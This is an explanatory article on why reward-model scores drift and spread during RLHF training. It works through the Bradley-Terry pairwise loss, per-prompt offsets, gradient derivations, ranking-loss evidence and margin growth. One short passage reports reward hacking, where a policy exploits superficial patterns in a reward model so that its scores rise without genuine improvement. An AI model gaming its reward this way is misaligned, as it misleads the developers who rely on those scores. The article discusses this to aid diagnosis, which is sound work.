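# Why reward-model scores drift and spread during training, and how to diagnose an unstable run

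## What does a reward model score, and what does an unstable score distribution look like?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which is meant to reflect how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a rule for tact or the right level of detail, but people can usually say which of two answers is better. Developers train the model on many of these choices, then use it in place of human judges.

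Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic process in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally run a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the language model (now called the policy) so that its responses earn higher scores. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler use that needs no further training. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

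Reward models that output a single number are now one of several sources of reward. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book still attributes most preference tuning to reward models trained on pairs. It reports that generative judges, language models that write an assessment before giving a verdict, tend to score lower on reward-model tests; verifiable rewards, such as those from a program that checks mathematical answers, belong to a separate training stage. *RLBFF* (2025) estimates that generative judges are also about a hundred times slower. Some developers have adopted them anyway, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training the language model jointly to judge and to write, with only a small set of human annotations.

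### From a preference pair to a score

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses. The response an annotator preferred is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Reward Modeling*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation for the open-source training library TRL, gives a short example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue." and the rejected response is "green." Real pairs are paragraphs long, and they often come from longer rankings. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

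Lambert notes that most developers keep only which response was preferred and discard how strongly. A pair rated 5 and 2 therefore enters the training data the same way as a pair rated 3 and 2, so the data don't specify how far apart the reward model's scores for two responses should be.

To produce a score, the underlying language model processes the prompt and the response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and computes a long list of numbers at each token, the hidden state. The reward model takes the hidden state at the last token, because only there has the model processed the whole text. A final linear layer, the score head, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, write this as a product of two vectors:

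r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, h the hidden state and w the weights of the score head. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, and the hidden state after "blue." is 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5. The score is 1.0 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.3. If the hidden state after "green." is 0.6, 1.0 and 0.125, that response scores 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5.

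This sum has no fixed range, so a score of 1.3 is neither a mark out of five nor a probability. The starting point is also arbitrary, because developers usually draw the score head's weights at random before training. Lambert's sample code also includes a bias in the head, a learned constant added to every score, which the formula of Hong and colleagues omits.

### The pairwise loss

What ties these numbers to human judgement is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. It derives from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, a statistical model of paired comparisons. The model gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge picks item i over item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j), so that an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. If one writes each strength as e^r, where r is the score, and divides through, the probability depends on the difference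 of the two scores alone:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training looks for the weights that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the pairwise loss, averaged over the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

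The difference inside the brackets is the margin. For the pair about the sky, it is 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8. The sigmoid of 0.8 is 0.69, so the reward model assigns a 69 per cent probability to a judge preferring "blue.", and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator had preferred "green.", the margin would be −0.8 and the loss 1.17. Two equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69, so a model that cannot tell the responses apart would have a loss of 0.69 on every pair. Scores of 101.3 and 100.5 would also give a loss of 0.37, because a constant added to both scores cancels in the subtraction.

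Developers also usually watch accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin. It is even cruder because it ignores the size of the margin.

### Four symptoms

"Unstable scores" can mean several different observations. They may turn up together, but each can also occur without the others.

The most noticeable sign of instability is a shift in the average score, which rises or falls over hundreds of steps, typically with chosen and rejected responses moving in the same direction. Interpreting the shift requires knowing which responses the average covers. TRL's trainer logs a mean reward, and Mintlify's *reward trainer*, a third-party version of the documentation, specifies that this figure pools chosen and rejected responses. A drop of 1 in the pooled mean may come from both groups falling by 1, which leaves the average margin unchanged, or from the rejected responses falling by 2 while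 the chosen ones stay put, which increases the margin by 2.

Scores can also spread apart while their average stays the same. They can differ between prompts or between responses to the same prompt, and a histogram of all scores mixes the two. Suppose two prompts have two responses each, and the four scores are 5, 4, −4 and −5. The histogram is the same however these scores are divided between the prompts, but the loss depends on the division. If the first prompt's responses score 5 and 4 and the second's score −4 and −5, the spread is mostly between prompts. Both margins are 1, and the loss on each pair is 0.31. If the first prompt's responses instead score 5 and −5 and the second's score 4 and −4, the two prompts have the same average and all of the spread is within prompts. The margins are then 10 and 8, and the loss on each pair is nearly zero.

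Hong and colleagues trained reward models on two language models of about three billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, and measured the distance between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses over one pass through the data. Both the average distance and its variance rose steadily. The distribution also became more skewed to the right, with a minority of pairs ending up much further apart than the rest. This is only indirect evidence about the scores, because a difference between hidden states contributes to the score margin only to the extent that it lies along the direction of the score head's weights.

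That skew is an example of a third symptom, a change in the distribution's shape. The mean and standard deviation can look normal while a long tail grows on one side or one hump splits into two. For example, if half the scores are 3 and half are −3, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 3, but a bell curve can have the same mean and standard deviation. Two humps are not necessarily a problem. They may appear because the model is separating chosen responses from rejected ones, as intended, or because two groups of prompts receive different typical scores. Tails are easy to miss because Hugging Face's trainer averages the highest and lowest scores over the logging interval, which is ten steps by default. If nine batches have a maximum of 3 and the tenth contains a response that scores 30, the logged maximum is 5.7.

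Finally, a response's score can jump around rather than drift steadily. It may be 1.3 at one step, −0.6 ten steps later and 1.1 ten steps after that. Scores can also differ between training runs. Two runs on the same data that differ only in their random seed may give the same response a 2 and a −5, yet agree on the order of nearly every pair. Even the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), with unchanged weights, can give the same response different scores on two occasions.

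### An invented training log

The following log is invented and uses round figures, but a real run could produce something like it. The score level is the average of the two means. The last two columns are calculated from the margin using the formulas above.

| Step | Chosen mean | Rejected mean | Score level | Margin | σ(margin) | Loss at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
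| 1000 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 2000 | −3.0 | −5.2 | −4.1 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The chosen mean, which is the average score of preferred responses, rose by 1.7 points between steps 500 and 1000, then fell by 5.1 between steps 1000 and 2000. The rejected mean rose by 1.2 and then fell by 6.1, so the margin between the two grew in both intervals. Someone who watches only the last column would miss these swings and think the run was healthy.

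Comparing scores across rows is misleading. The average chosen response scores −3.0 at step 2000, far below the average rejected response's score of −0.3 at step 500. If a developer decided at step 500 to discard every response scoring below zero, that threshold would discard most of the responses annotators preferred by step 2000, unless the scores were spread very widely around their mean.

The last column gives the loss at the average margin. The average loss over a real batch is higher whenever margins differ between pairs, because the loss curve bends upwards. If half the pairs at step 1000 have a margin of 3.4 and the other half have a margin of −1.0, the average margin is still 1.2, but the average loss is 0.67 instead of 0.26, and the accuracy is 50 per cent. A log of mean scores can hide the fact that the model gets half the pairs wrong, which is one reason to keep the loss and accuracy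 on the chart even though neither depends on the overall level of the scores.

In *Reward Model reward value range*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user was puzzled by a run in which the chosen responses averaged 0.22 and the rejected ones −1.24. Someone replied that the two values are arbitrary in themselves. Only the margin between them, 1.46, matters for the loss, and it corresponds to a preference probability of about 0.81.

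### Two other troubles that resemble it

In unstable optimisation, the fitting itself fails. The loss rises instead of falling, or the computation overflows and returns no valid number. The gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes as the weights change, often surges as well. If the invented log had ended with a loss of 1.9 at step 2000, the reward model would have been doing much worse than one that gave both responses the same score. Instead, the loss more than halves between the last two rows, even though the score level shifts by 5.6 points. A shifting score level can occur alongside unstable optimisation, but it doesn't prove that the optimisation is unstable.

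The other problem arises later, when a policy trains against the finished reward model. *GLM-5* (2026), a language model's technical report, describes reward hacking as a policy exploiting superficial patterns instead of genuinely improving. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that in image generators, scores keep rising late in training while the pictures develop artifacts and garish colours. Here the average score moves because the policy's responses change while the reward model's weights are frozen, whereas during reward-model training the weights change and the responses in the dataset stay the same. Rescoring an old response distinguishes the two cases, because a frozen reward model should return the same score, apart from small numerical differences.

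"Over-optimization" has two meanings. Lambert uses it for a policy that training has pushed too hard against an imperfect reward. Hong and colleagues use it for a reward model that overfits, meaning that its accuracy keeps rising on its training pairs and similar ones but stalls or falls on new prompts or on responses from unfamiliar language models. This overfitting does happen during reward-model training and may accompany any of the four symptoms. But it concerns accuracy on unseen pairs, so a chart of score levels cannot confirm it or rule it out.

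## Why can the average score drift while the loss keeps falling?

In the invented training log, the score level rose and then fell by 5.6 points while the loss kept falling. The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so moving both scores by the same amount doesn't change it. Why the level moves at all depends on how each training step changes the network's weights.

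### The offset that each prompt can take

Take any reward model and add to every score an amount C(x) that depends only on the prompt. It might be 3 for a question about tax and −40 for a request for a poem. For any pair, the new margin is

[r(x, y_chosen) + C(x)] − [r(x, y_rejected) + C(x)] = r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)

Adding an offset C(x) that depends only on the prompt changes neither the loss nor the accuracy, because it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the Bradley-Terry model "underdetermined" because every reward model has equivalents that differ from it only in C(x). They wanted to combine several reward models, and the median of five scores means little if each model has its own offset.

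Changing each prompt's offset can change the spread of scores without changing the loss. In the earlier example of spread, one prompt's responses scored 5 and 4, and the other's scored −4 and −5. Subtracting 4.5 from the first prompt's scores and adding 4.5 to the second's gives 0.5 and −0.5 for both prompts. The range of scores shrinks from ten points to one, but the loss on each pair is still 0.31.

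Statisticians knew of a milder form of this problem long before reward models existed. When the Bradley-Terry model ranks tennis players, adding the same constant to every player's score doesn't change any predicted result. The usual remedy is to make the scores sum to zero or to set one chosen player's score to zero (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, recommend the sum-to-zero rule because it minimises the total variance of the estimated scores, whereas a badly chosen reference player can add uncertainty to everyone else's scores. Both conventions pick one set of scores from many that fit equally well, without adding any information about the players.

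A preference dataset needs one such convention for every prompt, whereas a tennis ranking needs only one in total. In both cases the comparisons form a graph, where each item is a point and each comparison is a line between two points. Two tennis players who never met can still be compared through a chain of common opponents, and Fang and colleagues note that a global ranking requires a connected graph. Annotators normally compare only responses to the same prompt, so the graph of a preference dataset splits into separate parts, one per prompt. If nobody has compared one group of items with the rest, Wu and colleagues advise analysing the groups separately.

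With 1,000 prompts and two responses to each, there are 2,000 scores. The preferences constrain only the 1,000 differences between paired scores, leaving 1,000 free offsets, one for each prompt, that raise or lower both of its scores together. A connected tournament of 2,000 players would have only one free offset. Developers can therefore use pairwise data to estimate how much better one answer is than another to the same question, but not to determine whether a good answer to a hard question deserves a higher score than a mediocre answer to an easy one.

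This count treats every score as a separate unknown, but a reward model doesn't estimate scores separately. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that preference datasets are too small for that, because estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons and the datasets typically contain N/2. A reward model instead learns a single function of the text, which it can also apply to responses nobody has compared. Since all prompts share the weights of that function, a change that raises the scores for one prompt usually alters the scores for others. This links the offsets, but the link comes from the architecture and the course of training rather than from the annotators' choices.

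Sun and colleagues also argue for asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts, which they say could make reward modelling more effective. Such comparisons would also link the scores of different prompts. Once they connected all the prompts, only a single constant added to every score in the dataset would remain free.

### Losses that do fix the level

A pointwise loss compares each score with a label for that response alone, such as "acceptable" or "not acceptable". *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2022) shows that the common pointwise losses reach their minimum at one particular value of each score. For the logistic loss, that value's sigmoid equals the proportion of positive labels. If 69 per cent of annotators accept a response, the best score is 0.8 and the average loss is 0.62. Adding 1 to the score raises the loss to 0.71. Eisenstein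 and colleagues therefore did not adjust for offsets when they combined models trained on pointwise labels of factual consistency.

The gradient of a pointwise loss corrects drift in the average score, while that of a pairwise loss does not. *Understanding the Ranking Loss for Recommendation with Sparse User Feedback* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the slope of the logistic loss with respect to a score s as σ(s) for a negative example and σ(s) − 1 for a positive one. Averaged over a batch, the slope equals the average predicted probability minus the share of positive labels. If all scores rise, the average prediction exceeds that share, the average slope turns positive, and the next step lowers the scores.

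### Why freedom to drift is not a cause

A ball on a level table is free to roll, but it stays put until something pushes it. The most obvious candidate for a push is the bias in the score head, since it is added to every score and nothing else. Its gradient is easy to calculate. Write m for the margin. The slope of the pairwise loss is −σ(−m) with respect to the chosen score and +σ(−m) with respect to the rejected score. The bias raises both scores equally, so its gradient is the sum of the two:

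−σ(−m) + σ(−m) = 0

This holds for every pair, whatever the margin. Under plain gradient descent, the bias keeps its starting value for the entire run.

Rounding errors can make the cancellation inexact. Adam, the optimiser most developers use for language models, can magnify the remainder because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. But Adam rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step. At a learning rate of 0.00001, two thousand steps could move the bias about 0.02 in one direction, which is far too little to explain a fall of 5.6 points.

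The gradient on the other weights of the score head is −σ(−m) times the difference between the two hidden states. If an entry of the hidden state encodes only the prompt's topic, it is the same for both responses, so its weight in the head gets no gradient from that pair. The network below the head can still change the entry itself. Sustained drift therefore has to come through weights that the model also uses to distinguish responses.

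### One training step on one pair

We can see how the average score drifts while the loss falls by working through one step of plain gradient descent on a single pair. The derivation is an ordinary first-order expansion, not a published result about reward models, and it ignores everything an optimiser such as Adam adds.

Let g_w be the gradient of the chosen score, a list of how fast that score changes with each weight in the network, and let g_l be the same list for the rejected score. The subscripts stand for winner and loser. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is −σ(−m)(g_w − g_l). A step with learning rate η moves the weights in the opposite direction:

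change in weights = η σ(−m)(g_w − g_l)

For a small step, a score changes by the product of its own gradient and the change in the weights. This gives

change in chosen score = η σ(−m)(|g_w|² − g_w · g_l)

change in rejected score = η σ(−m)(g_w · g_l − |g_l|²)

where |g|² is the squared length of a gradient and g_w · g_l measures the overlap between the two. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin, and averaging the two lines gives the change in the pair's mean score:

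change in margin = η σ(−m) |g_w − g_l|²

change in mean = (η/2) σ(−m)(|g_w|² − |g_l|²)

To first order, the margin grows unless the two gradients are identical, because its change is proportional to the squared length of their difference, which can't be negative. The mean score rises if the chosen response has the longer gradient and falls if the rejected response does.

Suppose |g_w|² is 5, |g_l|² is 3, the overlap is 3.5 and η σ(−m) is 0.1. The squared distance between the gradients is 5 + 3 − 2 × 3.5 = 1, so the margin rises by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The mean score also rises by 0.05 × (5 − 3) = 0.1. The table compares this case with three others that have the same η σ(−m).

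| Squared length, chosen | Squared length, rejected | Overlap | Change in chosen score | Change in rejected score | Change in margin | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3.5 | +0.15 | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.5 | −0.05 | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.5 | +0.45 | −0.25 | +0.70 | +0.10 |

In the first three rows, the margin grows by the same amount, so the loss also falls by the same amount if the pairs start from the same margin. But the mean score rises in one row, falls in another and stays the same in the third, and a loss curve wouldn't show the difference. In the second row, the loss falls even though the preferred response's score drops, because the rejected response's score drops further.

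The bottom row shows that with little overlap, the chosen score rises, the rejected score falls and the margin grows quickly. With a large overlap, the scores move together and the margin grows slowly, but the mean moves just as far. Large overlaps are plausible in a reward model because the two responses share a prompt and often much of their wording, and the same weights process both.

The change in the mean equals η σ(−m) times the dot product of the average of the two gradients and their difference, g_w − g_l. The mean moves because the direction in weight space that separates the two responses is rarely at right angles to the direction that raises both. Even a small departure from a right angle can matter. If the average gradient is ten times as long as the difference, a cosine of 0.1 between them (an angle of about 84 degrees) is enough to move the mean as far as the margin.

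The mean score can drift even when a developer trains only the score head and freezes the rest of the network. The gradient of a score with respect to the head's weights is then the hidden state. In the earlier example about the sky, the hidden state after "blue." has a squared length of 5.25, the one after "green." has a squared length of 1.38, and σ(−m) is 0.31. A step with an exaggerated learning rate of 0.1 raises the score of "blue." from 1.30 to 1.45 and lowers that of "green." from 0.50 to 0.47. The margin widens to 0.99, and the mean rises from 0.90 to 0.96 because the chosen hidden state is longer. Many language models normalise the hidden state before the head, which makes the lengths more alike and weakens this effect, but changes in the layers below the head can also shift the mean.

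### From one step to a whole run

A training step on one pair also changes the scores of responses outside that pair. The score of another response with gradient g_z changes by η σ(−m) times the dot product of g_z and g_w − g_l. The average score on a fixed set of responses shifts by the average of these changes.

The average score drifts further when the shifts are consistently in the same direction. If each step moves the average by 0.01 in the same direction, 2,000 steps move it by 20 points. If the direction is random, they typically move it only about 0.45 points in total, because most of the shifts cancel. A consistent direction requires some systematic difference between chosen and rejected responses. For example, annotators may tend to prefer longer answers, and the features that detect length may also raise scores in general. The pairwise loss is the same at every average score,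 so it doesn't correct even random drift.

The factor σ(−m) gives more weight to badly ranked pairs. It is 0.73 for a pair with a margin of −1 and 0.05 for a pair with a margin of 3. Late in training, a minority of difficult or mislabelled pairs can contribute much of the gradient, and they may push the average score in a different direction from the easy pairs that dominated at the start. This is one way the average score could rise and then fall, as in the invented log, without any fault in the run.

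Adam rescales each weight's step separately, which also rescales that weight's contribution to the squared gradient lengths and can change which gradient is longer. Suppose the network had two weights, with chosen gradient (2, 1) and rejected gradient (1, 1.8). The squared lengths are 5 and 4.24, so plain gradient descent raises the mean. If Adam shrinks steps in the first weight to a tenth and leaves the second alone, the first weight's contribution to each squared length also shrinks to a tenth. The totals are then 1.4 and 3.34, and the mean falls. The margin grows in both cases. But Adam also mixes in gradients from earlier steps, so the current pair's margin may shrink on a given step if earlier pairs pushed the weights in the opposite direction.

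The average score can also keep drifting at almost its old pace when the loss can't fall much further. As the average margin in the log grows from 0.7 to 2.2, σ(−m) at that margin falls from 0.33 to 0.10. Under plain gradient descent, that alone would slow the drift by a factor of about three. But Adam divides by the recent size of the gradients, so if they all shrink together, its steps stay nearly the same size until the learning-rate schedule reduces them.

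Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the data. When it is applied to the score head and its bias, it multiplies all scores by the same factor just below one, which moves the average score towards zero and narrows the margins. The effect is usually small: at a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, two thousand steps shrink a weight by 0.02 per cent. Decay in the deeper layers can raise or lower scores, because a score isn't proportional to those weights.

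Finally, the logged average can move when the model hasn't changed, because each batch average includes the offsets of its prompts. If the model scores casual conversation around 2 and programming questions around −3, and the data file puts all the conversation first, the average will fall by about 5 points halfway through. Only the scores on a fixed reference set can show whether the model itself has drifted.

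### Score drifting in search and advertising

The clearest evidence of such drift comes from learning to rank, the field that trains models to order search results and advertisements. One of its standard losses, RankNet, is the pairwise loss applied to all pairs of documents with different relevance labels for the same query. The query corresponds to the prompt, and the documents correspond to the responses. Researchers in this field call a loss translation-invariant if adding a constant to all the scores leaves it unchanged. *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation* (2021) notes that most effective ranking losses are translation-invariant, and that this can cause trouble when one model learns to copy another's scores.

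Yan and colleagues at Google trained a network with three hidden layers on Istella, a public dataset of about 33,000 search queries with an average of 316 documents each, and plotted the average score over 100,000 steps. It drifted under all three translation-invariant losses. Their chart shows the three curves on one vertical axis from −1.5 to 1.5, in units of 10 for RankNet, 1,000 for the softmax loss (which compares all the documents for a query at once) and 10,000 for ApproxNDCG, a smooth approximation to a measure of ranking quality. RankNet, the pairwise loss, therefore drifted on a scale of about ten points, a hundred times smaller than softmax. Its curve is the relevant one for reward models.

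The paper also states, as a formal proposition, that a model trained with any translation-invariant loss will diverge, with its scores going to infinity as training continues. The proof shows only that a steady drift is compatible with an optimal loss, not that a drift must occur or continue forever. In the proof, gradient descent on the entire dataset at once settles near the optimum, so the scores stop changing. With small batches, the network changes between one batch and the next, so the steps over a full pass needn't cancel. Their total effect only has to leave the loss unchanged to first order, and shifting all scores by the same amount does that. The proof's final claim, that scores fail to converge "in most practical situations", is empirical.

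Most of the paper's numbers are for the softmax loss, which is identical to the pairwise loss when there are two documents and only one is relevant. On both public datasets, the softmax models failed the paper's stability test, while models with pointwise losses passed. The test fits a straight line to the last hundred or so average scores and compares the rise or fall along the line with the typical scatter around it. It detects a trend but is a poor measure of its size, because even a tiny drift fails if the scatter is smaller still.

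The softmax model's scores were still far from the relevance labels, which ranged from 0 to 4, even though its rankings were good. On Istella, its mean squared error was 16.8 million, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4,100 points, while its ranking quality was 0.698 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A pointwise model with scores close to the labels had a lower ranking quality of 0.679. Drift can't account for all of the softmax model's error. The paper's other measure of miscalibration, an average gap between scores and labels, was about 955. If every score had been off by the same constant, that gap would have roughly equaled the typical error, so the scores must also have varied widely around their average.

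The consequences were more serious in a trial on five months of data from Google's search advertising. The model trained continuously, and the system used the sigmoid of each score as the predicted probability of a click. With the softmax loss alone, the average predicted probability was 99.6 per cent below that of the existing pointwise model. When probabilities are small, lowering every score by about 5.5 points would produce that gap. The model also ranked advertisements 1.8 per cent worse, and correcting the probabilities afterwards couldn't repair the order. Yan and colleagues attribute the worse ranking to the long instability. Their best evidence is that combining softmax with a pointwise loss, which keeps the average score from drifting, gave a ranking 0.9 per cent better than the existing model's. But adding a pointwise loss changes more than the average score, and they tested only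 one system and disclosed only relative figures.

Later work has mostly repeated the warning without adding measurements over time. Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*, cite Yan and colleagues for the claim that scores may diverge in continued training. On Web30K, another public search dataset, their softmax model had a logistic loss of 23.8 when they read its scores as probabilities. Yan and colleagues reported 2.7 for the same loss on the same dataset, with hidden layers of the same size. A model that always predicted 50 per cent would get 0.69. The two groups' models also differed in ranking quality, so their training can't have been identical, but a gap this large is what one would expect if the preferences left the scores' level and range largely undetermined.

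The algebra carries over completely to reward models, but the amount of drift may differ. *Explain then Rank* (Yu, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about rankers built on BERT, an early language model, which read a query and a document much as a reward model reads a prompt and a response. The network in Yan's experiment was tiny by current standards, used 220 precomputed numbers per document and trained for 100,000 steps. Reward models have billions of weights, start from a language model that has already been trained, and often see their data only once at a low learning rate. A shorter run gives drift less time to build up, while larger gradients and more overlap between responses could speed it up. The size of each effect is unknown.

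### What is known about language models

A similar drift can occur in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In place of a score, DPO uses a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under a frozen reference model. The loss is again minus log sigmoid of a difference, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy starts out identical to the reference model. If training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 4 and that of the rejected response by 10, the margin rises from 0 to 0.6 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.44, although the policy is now about 55 times less likely to write the response people preferred. Unlike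 a uniform shift in reward-model scores, this drift changes the policy's behaviour, because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one and whatever the pair loses goes to other responses. A reward model can lower every score for a prompt by 4 without changing any comparison between responses to it.

There is very little direct evidence of drift in the average scores of reward models themselves. No published study appears to have tracked the average score of a fixed set of responses throughout the training of a language reward model. Hong and colleagues measured distances between hidden states, which don't depend on the level of the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues had 25 models for each task and model size that differed only in their random seeds, an almost ideal collection for studying offsets. On the two tasks with preference pairs, the accuracies of models of the same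 size had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But the researchers had added a small penalty that keeps each pair's scores centred near zero to stop the offsets from differing, so their runs can't show how much the offsets would have drifted without it.

The one-step formula has a similar gap. It ties the direction of drift to the gradient lengths of chosen and rejected responses, but nobody seems to have reported those lengths for a reward model of realistic size. A developer could fill both gaps in a single run by rescoring a few hundred fixed responses at every checkpoint and recording the two gradient lengths for a sample of pairs.

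## Why do the scores spread apart as training continues?

Adding the same constant to both scores for a prompt leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, but scaling them changes it. If the scores 1.3 and 0.5 double to 2.6 and 1.0, the margin grows from 0.8 to 1.6 and the loss falls from 0.37 to 0.18. If the annotator had preferred the other response, the same doubling would have raised the loss from 1.17 to 1.78. Preferences therefore limit how far apart the scores should be only where annotators sometimes choose the lower-scored response. Otherwise, a wider margin always lowers the loss.

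### How disagreement limits a margin

Suppose many people compare the same two responses and a share p of them prefer the first. Write m for the first response's score minus the second's. The average loss is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

and its slope with respect to m is σ(m) − p. As long as σ(m) is below p, widening the margin lowers the loss. Once σ(m) exceeds p, widening it further raises the loss. The best margin is the one where σ(m) equals p:

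m = log(p / (1 − p))

If three in four people prefer the first response, the average loss is lowest when the margin between the two scores is log 3, or 1.10. The best margin is 2.20 if 90 per cent prefer the first response and 4.60 if 99 per cent do. In the three-in-four case, tripling the margin from 1.10 to 3.30 would raise the average loss from 0.56 to 0.86.

Disagreement among people thus sets the unit of the scores. Under one set of assumptions, spelled out by Sun and colleagues, each annotator judges consistently but has personal biases, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. The more these biases vary relative to the difference in quality, the closer p is to one half and the smaller the best margin. If clearer guidelines raised agreement from 75 to 90 per cent, the best margin would double, even though neither response had improved.

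Most preference datasets don't record p, because each response typically appears in only one comparison. One annotator's choice gives an observed share of 1, and the formula gives no finite value for that share. The loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.31 at a margin of 1 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.00005 at 10, but it never reaches zero.

### When no finite scores fit best

Statisticians met this problem when they ranked sports teams. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) states Ford's 1957 condition for a finite fit. However you divide the teams into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. If group A won every match against group B, doubling the strength of every team in A would make the observed results more probable, and so would every further doubling. Each doubling adds log 2, or 0.69, to the score of every team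 in A.

In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan (2000) describe Ford's condition as necessary and sufficient. They link it to separation in logistic regression, where some choice of weights puts every observation on the correct side. They also note that when a fitting program reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because some estimates are infinite.

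A single preference pair fails Ford's condition because the chosen response won the only comparison. A longer ranking fails too. If a labeller ranks nine responses from best to worst, the higher-ranked response wins each of the 36 resulting pairs, so wherever the ranking is split, every response above the split has beaten every response below it. A finite fit needs a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A cycle can occur only if a second labeller disagrees with the first, or if one labeller judges the pairs separately and contradicts an earlier choice.

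*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how a single comparison can spoil a fit. Three options have true scores of 1, 0 and 0, so the first should beat either of the others 73 per cent of the time. The dataset compares the first option with the second 1,000 times, which is enough to estimate that margin well, but compares it with the third only once. There is a 27 per cent chance that the third option wins that comparison, which puts its fitted score infinitely far above the first's. Otherwise the fit correctly ranks the first option above the third, but by an infinite margin instead of 1. The paper also proves that for any dataset size above 500 comparisons, there is a problem of this kind where the fitted scores have at least a 9 per cent chance of an arbitrarily large loss on new comparisons.

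In this example every option has its own score, but a reward model computes all scores with one shared function. Suppose 100 pairs each offer a short and a long answer, and length is the only difference the model can detect. If the annotators chose the long answer in 75 pairs, the best margin is 1.10 for all 100, even though nobody labelled any pair twice. Disagreement across similar pairs therefore limits the margin just as disagreement about one pair would.

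That limit disappears if the model can tell the 100 pairs apart and learn the 25 exceptions individually. When a developer freezes the network and trains only the score head, the task becomes a logistic regression on the difference between the two hidden states, as Sun and colleagues note for any fixed set of features. If some set of head weights gives every chosen response the higher score, all the margins can grow indefinitely. Such weights nearly always exist when the hidden state has at least as many entries as there are pairs. A dataset of 50,000 pairs is usually too large for that, but training the whole network adjusts billions of weights. That gives the model ample capacity to memorise the exceptions, though it may need several passes through the data.

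### How fast the margins grow

Once every training pair has a positive margin, plain gradient descent keeps widening the margins, but more and more slowly, because the factor σ(−m) in each step shrinks. In a simple example, one pair's margin m starts at zero and grows at the rate σ(−m) per unit of training time. This is the one-step formula from the previous section with the squared distance between the gradients held constant.

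| Training time | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |

Every tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to the margin and cuts the loss to about a tenth. On a chart with a linear scale, the loss looks flat by the third row, but the margin is still growing.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that whole datasets behave this way when the model is linear and some set of weights classifies every example correctly. After t steps of gradient descent, the weights are

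w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The formula also implies that the margins spread apart. A pair with a margin of 4 under ŵ ends up with about four times the margin of the pairs with the smallest margins, so the gap between them grows as 3 log t.

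Reward-model training departs from these assumptions because it updates all the layers, runs for a limited number of steps and usually uses Adam. Soudry and colleagues show on a small dataset that Adam settles on a different direction from gradient descent. Adam should also widen the margin at a different rate, because its steps don't have to shrink along with σ(−m). If the steps in the single-pair example were all the same size, the margin would grow in proportion to training time until the learning-rate schedule slowed it. Logarithmic growth is therefore a poor forecast for a run with Adam, where margins could grow considerably faster.

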